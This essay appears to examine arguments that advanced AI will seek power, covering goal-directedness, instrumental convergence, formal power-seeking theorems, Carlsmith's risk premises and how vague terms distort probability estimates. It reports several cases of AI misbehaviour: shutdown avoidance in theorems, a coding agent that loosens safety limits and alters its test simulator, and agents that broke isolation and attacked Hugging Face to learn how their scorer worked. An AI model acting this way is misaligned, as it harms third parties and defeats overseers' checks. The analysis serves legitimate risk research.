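A system that steers persistently also has a reason to seek a certain kind of power. Levinstein and Rushing compare two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still catch the flight. Money gives the traveller power because it makes the plan robust to surprises. But what makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A car is much less useful to someone who can't drive, and a doctorate in finance won't help anyone get a part in a Hollywood film. We can therefore predict that a capable and persistent AI system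 would try to get whatever makes its own plans robust, but not that it would try to control things that humans need.

### Goals as explanations and goals as inner causes

Interpretationism is the view in philosophy of mind that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that those beliefs and desires best explain. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to ChatGPT. On this view, machines with goals are common, because the easiest way to predict the behavior of a machine such as a chess program is often to assume that it wants to win.

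Different goals can explain the same behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, "it wants to open chests" and "it wants keys" would have led to similar predictions, so someone who had seen only the training could not have known which to trust. Anyone who wants to know whether a powerful AI system will be safe in a new situation has the same problem.

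Looking inside a system could help show whether it has a goal. Two programs could both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by working out the consequences of each move and the other by looking up its moves in a long table. They would behave identically until someone changed the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program could then adapt, while the second would keep making the moves in its table. If a goal is an inner representation that causes behaviour, only the first program could plausibly have one.

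It is hard to tell whether current AI systems have goals of this kind, because researchers still struggle to interpret what happens inside them. How developers train these systems does not show whether they do, either. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes external optimisation, which is what training rewards, from internal optimisation, which is what the trained system computes to choose its responses. If a developer rewards a system for keeping people on a website, the resulting system might represent and pursue that outcome, pursue something else that tended to go with it, or not internally optimise anything. Even a clear internal goal need not be dangerous, because it might concern only the present conversation.

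### Grace's objections and a reply

Grace's first objection is that the argument may fail the equivocation test, because "goal-directedness" may change meaning between its steps. Commercial pressure and training may favour one kind, while the danger comes from another. If "goal-directed" means "maximises utility", most goals are alarming, but it is doubtful that people will build such systems. If weak pseudo-agents also count as goal-directed, people will certainly build goal-directed systems, but those systems have no general drive to take control.

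She describes what the world might look like if this gap matters. In that world, some AI systems try to direct traffic well and others try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast business conditions, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way.

Her second objection is that even if several forces do push AI systems towards maximising utility, nobody knows how strong those forces are or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. So we can't tell from a list of the forces whether they will cause one within any particular time.

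Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer the first objection by using an undemanding definition throughout. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, and they expect people to build such systems because people have objectives. They agree with Grace that a system which drives a car from one place to another can meet this definition safely. But they argue that a system that reliably achieves something nobody has achieved before must, almost by definition, find new ways of doing so. They think most of these ways will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

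They expect competition to make objectives harder over time. An AI system that places advertisements well might be enough to win an election, but only until the other party has one too. They answer the second objection by saying that they are asking whether humanity will eventually reach a safe state, not when a disaster might happen. They argue that if developers keep building systems for increasingly hard objectives, the systems will at some point become dangerous. They think any objective that would make the world permanently safe, such as preventing everyone else from building a destructive AI, is already hard enough to be dangerous. They concede that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than precise quantitative arguments.

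This reply avoids equivocation, but the argument now depends on the claim that hard objectives require dangerous methods. The eradication of smallpox gives a reason to doubt that claim. It was once beyond anyone's ability, and humanity achieved it through the work of many people who each did a limited job. Many limited AI systems working under human managers might achieve other difficult things in the same way. Jenner and Treutlein would count the managers and the machines together as one goal-directed system. But if the humans in that system still make the important decisions, it is not clear whom the system would be taking power from. The worry is more convincing if the humans approve plans they can no longer understand.

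The two sides also disagree about whether people will correct their mistakes in time. Grace expects customers to avoid systems with harmful side effects. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people will mostly avoid building systems they know to be harmful, but they fear that people may not notice the harm, or that safety methods will work well up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail.

### From useful to catastrophic power

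Suppose that advanced AI systems do have goals in some suitable sense. The argument then relies on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad shows that this name covers claims of very different strength:

- **Goal Realization:** Several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
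- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue these things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Nick Bostrom's well-known statement of instrumental convergence treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even agents that pursue power usually want only a moderate amount. Most people want a salary, few commit robbery to get rich, and very few would like to rule the world. The power-seeking argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most of the familiar examples support only the weaker claims.

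The comparison with humans helps only if AI systems would have something like our scruples. People who fear AI takeover usually reply that the systems will be misaligned. Thorstad answers that misalignment also comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Misalignment would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if the system cared far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

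Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such systems. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He concludes that systems that understand morality well are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence about what it understands, but much weaker evidence about what it would do. Thorstad himself separates the two in his 2024 paper, and says that anyone who thinks superintelligent agents would lack moral *motivation* has to argue for it. Anyone who thinks they would have that motivation also needs an argument.

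The word "power" is also ambiguous, and Thorstad thinks most versions of the argument pay too little attention to this problem. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three kinds of power. Resource control is power over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. Goal-robust power is being in a good position to achieve the goal one actually has. Goal-agnostic power is being in a good position to achieve many of the goals one might have, as judged by an observer who doesn't know one's actual goal. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, but the office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the media.

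An agent with a distant goal usually has a reason to seek goal-robust power, but the kind of power that threatens people is control of resources. A great mathematician who wants to prove theorems would want to stay alive and would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she might not want to spend years getting rich. An AI system might want humans around as trading partners, or might see them as a threat to its survival. Levinstein and Rushing are largely agnostic about which is more likely. They put the probability that a highly advanced AI system would pursue power in an existentially threatening way at 25%.

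The philosopher Christian Tarsney is somewhat more favourable to the argument. *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, his 2025 paper, formally defines instrumental convergence and finds some truth in it. He agrees that it may not predict much, because without knowing an agent's final goals we often can't say which of its options would give it more power. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with total control, so there is less need to know what the goal is. If he is right, instrumental convergence is a better guide to the AI systems people fear most than to other systems. Thorstad's question about scruples would remain, because an agent that could easily take total control might have other values that stop it.

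### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically, using the definition of power given earlier, which is close to goal-agnostic power. For example, a robot might be able to either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which has which. Four of the six possible arrangements put the highest reward in the room, so a robot that maximises its long-term reward will avoid shutting down in most arrangements.

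The theorems generalise this. Suppose that the futures an agent can reach from state A include a copy, with the states relabelled, of those it can reach from state B. Then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards give A more power than B as give B more power than A. Under some further conditions, moving to A also tends to be the better choice. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so it is usually a poor choice. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

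Thorstad mainly objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown is not a tendency to disempower humanity. If an AI system is already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown makes the situation worse, but the theorems do not show that it would try. Keeping one's options open also does not clearly require getting rid of people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

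To test the theorem's reasoning, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. This would mean that developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. It seems more natural to think that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same and would not be tempted by their number. But if the number of states matters so little, it is hard to conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

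The number of possible rearrangements is also weak evidence of which values an agent is likely to have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement.

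These are good objections to the theorems, but they do not show that training will produce acceptable values. Whether it does depends on how people train AI systems, and Turner's model does not include training.

### A theorem with stronger assumptions

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a more alarming result from more specific assumptions. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes without regard to how the system brings them about. Because a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, the system maximises a proxy, such as a score learned from people's choices between examples. The theorem gives the least information about the true preferences that the proxy must contain for a highly capable system to be safe:

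information ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, ε)

Here *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it chose. V is the level of value below which a result counts as catastrophic. The small number ε is roughly the value expected from a capable system that maximises an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ, and it grows as ε shrinks.

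The 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which good outcomes will be possible. If each has a small chance of being possible, the proxy has to identify a great many of them. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an outcome is the whole history of what a coding agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them.

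The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With *p* at one in a billion, V at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, it is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is small by the standards of AI training. The requirement would be prohibitive only if *p* were many orders of magnitude smaller or ε were astronomically small.

The theorem also assumes that the system knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and that the proxy is fixed before the system starts learning about the environment. It further assumes that the value of an outcome is independent of which outcomes are attainable and of the value of every other outcome. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because it means that you can't learn anything about an outcome's value from the value of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax it by allowing groups of equally good outcomes, but still treat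 the groups as independent.

Grace gives a reason to think values are easier to learn than this. AI systems learn from examples what human faces look like, and they almost never generate a face without a nose. If they can learn our values equally well, the independence assumption fails and the bound no longer applies. Jenner and Treutlein worry that a system might instead learn values that are nearly right in simple situations that humans understand easily but wrong elsewhere.

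"Catastrophe" also has a technical meaning in the theorem. It is any result whose value falls below a threshold, which is at most the value a designer could expect from a system that knew nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. In one example, a coding agent assigned to reduce outages on an energy grid loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator that tests its code, creating a serious risk of a blackout. A blackout would be a disaster, but it would not permanently disempower humanity.

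Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy can be useful if the system's capabilities are limited enough, and they suggest that updating the objective during use might reduce the danger. Their results cover any objective that today's industrial methods produce. But developers often stop training a system before they release it, so the released system is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave to future research when such a system is safe, including whether it might behave *as if* it were maximising a consequentialist objective. So the theorem applies to utility maximisers, and its relevance to real AI systems depends on what kind of goals they have.

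### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace some of this argument with measurements. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to quantify the interpretationist reading, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is roughly how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They tested the method only on a small scale, and a high score in one environment does not guarantee that the same goal will predict behaviour in another.

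In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested language models for goal-directedness, which they defined as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. They used subtasks to estimate the abilities that a larger task required, so that they could tell whether a model was unable to do better or was not fully using its abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. These models are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it separates effort from ability.

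Its main limitation for the power-seeking argument is that it measures pursuit of an *assigned* goal, so a system that persistently pursued a different goal could get a low score.

People who report that an AI system has unwanted goals often rely on looser evidence. In the 2025 paper *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to credit animals with human traits, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and his colleagues recommend that research on scheming avoid these mistakes. Their criticism does not mean that AI systems never scheme.

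### What motivated the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify a system's goals, even with a lot of evidence. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and using an automated scorer to judge the results. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

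"Seemed" is appropriate because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. They had too much material to analyze by themselves, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents they were studying and about 1,300 transcripts that included those agents' written reasoning.

The agents clearly had goals in the sense of persistent steering. They spent days looking for ways to get a passing score, and tried new approaches when they thought the old ones would not work. It is much harder to say which goal best explains everything they did. The obvious candidate is passing their own tests, but some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Perhaps they wanted the group to succeed, had picked up a habit of cooperating from their training, or thought the group's discoveries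 would help them too. If "goals" means inner representations, the agents' written reasoning is some evidence of what caused their behaviour, but it does not directly show the computations behind it.

The incident also bears on Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because understanding that the attack was not allowed did not stop the agents from joining it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside the scope of their tasks. Nothing in their reported motive suggests that they wanted lasting power over anyone, so the attack is much better evidence for Goal Pursuit than for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

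Which of these descriptions is correct matters for predicting what similar agents would do next, though the attack did Hugging Face the same harm regardless. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little use for power once the test is over, but one that wants its group to succeed at whatever the group takes up might have a use for power indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

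## Assigning a probability to a premise whose terms are unclear

Before decision analysts ask anyone for a probability, they often check the question with Ronald Howard's clairvoyant test. The imagined clairvoyant knows every fact about the past, present and future but will not guess what a vague question means. If the clairvoyant could answer without asking for clarification, the question is ready for a probability. "Will petrol be expensive next year?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask where, and how much counts as expensive. "Will the average price of unleaded petrol in Britain on 1 March be above £1.50 a litre, according to the government's figures?" comes close enough to passing.

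"Advanced AI will have goals" fails the clairvoyance test badly, because the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether a household robot that acts only by reflex counts as having goals. People will give the claim a probability anyway, but it is hard to know what they mean by that number. Someone who answers 60% may know exactly what they mean by "goals" and be unsure what developers will build, or they may be confident about what developers will build and feel that the word fits it fairly well.

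### Separating the facts from the word

As an invented example, suppose the advanced AI people build will be one of two kinds. The strong kind keeps steering towards outcomes far beyond the task it was given, and looks for new methods when people get in its way. The weak kind also works around obstacles, but only within its task, and stops when the task is finished. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with the strong kind and 0.5% with the weak kind, which people can still misuse or rely on too much.

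Which kind people will build is a question of fact, so it can have a probability. With a 10% credence in the strong kind, the total is:

P(catastrophe) = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.45%

Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support a single number might allow any credence from 2% to 40% in the strong kind. The total then ranges from 0.69% to 4.3%, a sixfold difference that comes entirely from uncertainty about what people will build.

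The word "goals" does not appear in this calculation. Suppose Anna and Ben accept all of these figures, including the 10% credence in the strong kind, but Anna says that both kinds of AI have goals and Ben says that only the strong kind does.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that advanced AI will have goals | 100% | 10% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it has goals | 1.45% | 10% |
| Total probability of catastrophe | 1.45% | 1.45% |

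Anna and Ben give the premise very different probabilities but agree on the probability of catastrophe. Multiplying a number from one by a number from the other gives the wrong answer. Anna's 100% multiplied by Ben's 10% gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, nearly seven times too high. Ben's 10% multiplied by Anna's 1.45% gives about 0.15%, a tenth of the correct figure. This is equivocation again, and it is easier to miss than in a verbal argument because a percentage looks the same whichever reading produced it.

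"Strong" and "weak" are vague too, but this does less harm. If a system falls between the two groups, we can add a third group with its own chance of catastrophe, or put the system in either existing group and adjust that group's chance. The total chance of catastrophe should come out about the same.

The choice of word does matter in two situations. One is when people act on the word. If a law banned AI systems with goals, a court's reading of "goals" would affect what developers built, though the clairvoyant could foresee the court's decision. The other is when the unclear word describes what we care about, as "catastrophe" does.

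### Averaging over readings

Someone who can't choose between Anna's reading and Ben's might give each a weight of one half and conclude that advanced AI has a 55% chance of having goals. That is reasonable if they want to know what a particular speaker meant, because there is probably a fact about that. If no fact favours either reading, it is unclear what the 55% is a probability of.

Using the 55% figure in later calculations can also produce a wrong total. The average of Anna's and Ben's figures for catastrophe if AI has goals is about 5.7%, and 55% of that is 3.1%, more than twice the correct total of 1.45%. Calculating the total separately under each reading gives 1.45% both times, so there is no need to average.

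Averaging causes a different problem when people use it to replace a range of credences with a single one. *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, a blog post, points out that such averages change in mysterious ways as evidence comes in. Suppose one adviser gives the strong kind a probability of 2% and another gives it 40%, for an average of 21%. A test then produces a result that is five times as likely if the AI is of the strong kind as if it isn't. The advisers should move to about 9% and 77%, which average 43%, but someone who started from 21% would move to 57%.

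The two methods agree if we also give more weight to the adviser who better predicted the result. Changing the weights makes sense for advisers, since the weights can represent how much we trust each one, but not for readings of a word, because no test result can show that Anna's use of "goals" is more accurate than Ben's.

### Belief in a borderline claim

Supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable reading, needs no weights. If people build the strong kind of AI, "Advanced AI has goals" is true on both Anna's reading and Ben's. If they build the weak kind, it is true on Anna's reading and false on Ben's, so it is neither true nor false. The premise therefore has a 10% chance of being true on every reading, no chance of being false on every reading, and a 90% chance of being neither true nor false. These are ordinary probabilities, and the clairvoyant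 would know which of the three cases holds.

These figures do depend on which readings are acceptable. If we add a reading on which only perfect utility maximisers have goals, the 10% falls almost to zero. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, argues that we cannot use supervaluation to decide which readings to allow without circularity. If the only acceptable reading is the correct one, nothing is indeterminate. To allow more than one, we have to say that it is indeterminate which reading is correct, but supervaluation was supposed to explain indeterminacy.

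The blog post has a different objection to supervaluation. "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries" would be true in any perfectly precise language, but it is false in English. Similarly, every precise reading of "goal" implies that a system acquires its first goal at an exact step of its training. Supervaluation would therefore make it true that such a step exists, which is hard to believe.

Field wants to explain how a person's attitude to a borderline claim differs from ordinary ignorance. If you know all about Joe's income, savings and debts, and he is a borderline case of being rich, Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate whether he is rich. Speculating about the inside of a black hole is different, because there are facts about it even if nobody could ever discover them.

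He proposes that we believe a claim only as strongly as we expect it to be determinately true:

Q(A) = P(A is determinately true)

Here Q is the person's actual degree of belief, and P is an ordinary probability, which Field treats as a fictitious aid to calculation. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that Sam is determinately rich, a 50% chance that he is determinately not rich, and a 20% chance that he is a borderline case. Under Field's rule, you should then believe to degree 0.3 that he is rich and to degree 0.5 that he isn't. The remaining 0.2 is your degree of belief that he is a borderline case. You should still be certain that he is either rich or not rich, because Field keeps the laws of classical logic. For claims that could not be borderline, his rule gives the usual probabilities.

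If Anna's and Ben's readings are the acceptable ones, our degree of belief that advanced AI will have goals should be 0.1, and our degree of belief that it won't should be 0. This looks strange, but it fits the way a well-informed person might refuse to take either side.

Missing evidence can produce a similar shortfall. If the probability of the strong kind lies between 2% and 40%, the probability of the weak kind lies between 60% and 98%. The two lowest values add up to only 62%. Field argues that the two cases differ despite this resemblance, partly because the lowest values leave out crucial information about the range.

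Field's answer is only one of several. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes a person who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. The person remembers exactly what they said, but their words were ambiguous, and they were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. How strongly they should believe that they promised depends on what it is for a claim to be borderline:

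| What a borderline claim is | Belief that there was a promise | Belief that there was no promise |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, but nobody can find out which | Perhaps 50% | Perhaps 50% |
| Neither true nor false | 0% | 0% |
| Both true and false | 100% | 100% |
| True to some degree, such as 0.6 | 60% | 40% |

Williams notes that philosophers have reached no consensus about this. So two people who know all the same facts, and make no mistakes about them, could still give any answer from 0% to 100%. We don't have to choose a row to estimate the risk from advanced AI, because the weak kind of AI brings a 0.5% chance of catastrophe whichever row we choose for the claim that it has goals.

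### When the unclear word describes what we care about

The unclear word is harder to drop if our values depend on it. A future in which humanity is prosperous but permanently powerless might be a borderline case of an existential catastrophe. If we can say directly how bad this future would be, we can use that judgement and ignore the label. But someone might care a great deal about whether humanity is still in charge, and find that no further fact settles whether it is.

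Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, works through a case of this type. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha knows exactly what the machine will do, but it is indeterminate whether Omega will be him. He can invest some money now, which will make Omega rich, or reject the offer and spend the money on a last party. Williams gives the results these values for Alpha:

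| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, the expected values would be 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, Williams lets Alpha take any action that is best on some reading, rather than averaging the columns. Alpha should choose between these actions at random, giving each a chance equal to the share of readings that favour it.

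Alpha must then keep to his choice. Suppose he invests and is then offered half his money back if he cancels Omega's reward. Accepting looks sensible if Omega is not Alpha. But investing and then cancelling leaves him with +5 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if not, which is worse in both cases than not investing. To prevent this, Williams has Alpha discard any reading on which his earlier action was a mistake, so once Alpha has invested, he is committed to treating Omega as himself.

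The philosopher Adam Elga found a problem with this rule. Suppose that Alpha can earn a few extra dollars, worth +1, by waiting five minutes before he decides, and that he knows he will then choose at random. Waiting is worth +56 if Omega is Alpha, compared with +100 for investing now, and −94 if Omega is not Alpha, compared with −90 for rejecting now. So on both readings he should turn down the extra money, even though waiting seems obviously better because he could still do whatever he would have done now.

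Williams offers several solutions. In the boldest, Alpha assumes that he will act rationally later, and what counts as rational depends on the reading. On the reading where Omega is Alpha, he expects to invest after the delay, so waiting is worth +101. On the other reading, he expects to reject, so waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now the best option on both readings. When Alpha acts after the delay, he also decides, arbitrarily, whether Omega is him.

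The rule forbids compromise. In another of Williams's examples, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and the doctors can choose an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If they were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the reading that counts the patient as alive, and no treatment is best on the other. The rule forbids the cheap treatment because it is best on neither reading.

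This is hard to accept as advice about humanity's future. If it is indeterminate whether a prosperous but powerless humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe, the rule could require us to choose at random between an enormous effort to prevent this future and no effort. A moderate effort seems more reasonable, especially when the decision belongs to many people who use the word differently. The requirement to keep to one reading is more useful. A company that calls its AI system a mere tool when regulators ask about its goals, and an autonomous colleague when customers ask, benefits from both readings without accepting the drawbacks of either.

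Sarah Moss objects even to that requirement. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy*, she argues that what it is rational to do now depends on your present state of mind, not on what you did in the past. On this view, if Alpha now sincerely thinks of Omega as someone else, his earlier investment does not make it irrational to cancel. The bold version of Williams's account partly answers this, because making up your mind leaves you with a present belief that can constrain what you do next. But that doesn't help with someone who has forgotten the decision or lost the belief. Companies and governments change staff and forget things too, so if we want them to keep to one reading, they will have to write it down.

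### How much the wording changes forecasts

If people often give probabilities for claims whose meaning they have not settled, rewording the claims should change their answers. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", which would exist once machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

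The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not reach 50% for full automation of labour until 2116. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that these dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect today. The 69-year gap is still informative, because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly every one.

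Differences between the two groups of respondents can explain only a little of this gap, because Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random and hundreds of people answered each one. But the questions differed in more than their definitions. The people who forecast full automation had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the words "task" and "occupation" and how much from these other differences.

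The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when its concepts are clear. The researchers predicted that an event would happen sooner when asked for the year by which it would have a certain probability than when asked for its probability by a certain year. So a gap between two forecasts doesn't by itself show that a word in one of them is unclear.

The survey also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The second probability should be lower, since inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Different people again answered the two versions, so no one was necessarily inconsistent. Chance could explain more of this gap than of the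 69-year gap, because many people answer such questions with round numbers, and a few people answering differently can move the median from 5% to 10%. The second version may also have drawn higher answers because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by replacing unclear words with lists of tests. For its question about "weakly general" AI, forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person), do well on a test of common-sense language understanding and on the mathematics section of a university entrance exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as "general" AI, a system must pass a much harder Turing test, score highly on exam questions and programming problems, and have the robotic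 skill to assemble a complicated model car.

Forecasters have long expected the "general" system to arrive several years after the "weakly general" one. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so some of the gap could come from differences in who answered each one, although the two groups overlap. Most of it probably comes from differences between the tests. A person could consistently expect the exam results soon and the model car much later, so this gap, unlike the 69-year gap in the survey, can be explained without assuming that anyone was confused.

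Both Metaculus questions come much closer to passing the clairvoyant test than "When will AI be generally intelligent?" does. But a question can pass the test without capturing what people wanted to know. A system that could assemble the car and pass the hard Turing test, but had never learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, could count as "general" without counting as "weakly general". Anyone who quotes either date as the arrival of human-level AI is using the unclear concept again.

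A survey about AI and goals could describe the strong and weak kinds of system, then ask respondents how likely people are to build each kind and which kinds they would say have goals. If two experts gave 20% and 90% for "advanced AI will have goals", their answers to these questions would show whether they expected different systems or only used the word "goals" differently.

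## How doubt about one premise reaches the conclusion

The simplest way to pass doubt from premises to a conclusion is to multiply. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a credence on the supposition that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Credence | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | The systems may not be feasible by 2070 |
| Incentives | 80% | Many useful tasks may not need planning or an understanding of power |
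| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training and testing may remove most unwanted power-seeking |
| Power-seeking | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| Disempowerment | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| Catastrophe | 95% | A future that AI systems control may still be a good one |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after publishing this figure, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treats all these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high credences for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

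If Carlsmith halved his credence in any one premise and left the others unchanged, the product of his credences would halve too. But he admits that the premises are imprecise, so two people who disagree about one of them may have different claims in mind. He thinks one person can still keep to a single interpretation throughout, and that the final claim, that humans will be permanently disempowered by 2070, is less ambiguous than the steps that lead to it.

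### Long chains of cautious estimates

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps tends to make a risk look too small, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps makes its conclusion seem less likely. If each step is given 80%, the conclusion has a probability of 51% when the argument is divided into three steps, but 11% when the same argument is divided into ten.

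Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and adds that people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the later ones as less likely than they should. He also notes that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. For this last reason he regards his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

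As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises: that the systems will be feasible, that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and that the dangerous ones will disempower humanity catastrophically. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He acknowledges that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. But a short argument can mislead too, because readers may overlook how many things have to happen.

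In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Most of his hope of survival came from the possibility that advanced AI takes longer to arrive than he expects. He suspected that 77% was too low, partly because he had estimated it quickly and might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

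### When premises share an unclear word

Multiplying separate estimates is safe only if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of another. Premises about the same kind of machine are rarely independent. Suppose an argument has three premises about AI systems that plan, and there is a 50% chance that the systems' planning will work in new situations. If it does, each premise has an 80% chance of being true. If it works only in familiar situations, each premise has a 20% chance.

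Each premise considered alone has a 50% chance of being true, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is 26%, because if the first is true, the planning probably works in new situations, which makes the other two more likely. Someone who multiplied the separate estimates would miss about half of the risk. Carlsmith uses conditional credences to avoid this mistake.

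As with "goal", a weaker reading of "agentic planning" makes Possibility and Incentives easier to believe and the premises about danger harder to believe. Measuring how much the choice of reading matters therefore requires applying the new reading to every premise and estimating them all again. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% doesn't test this, because he set all the credences low together or high together. He also drew the credences from ranges, which gave a narrower result but left out some of the connections between premises.

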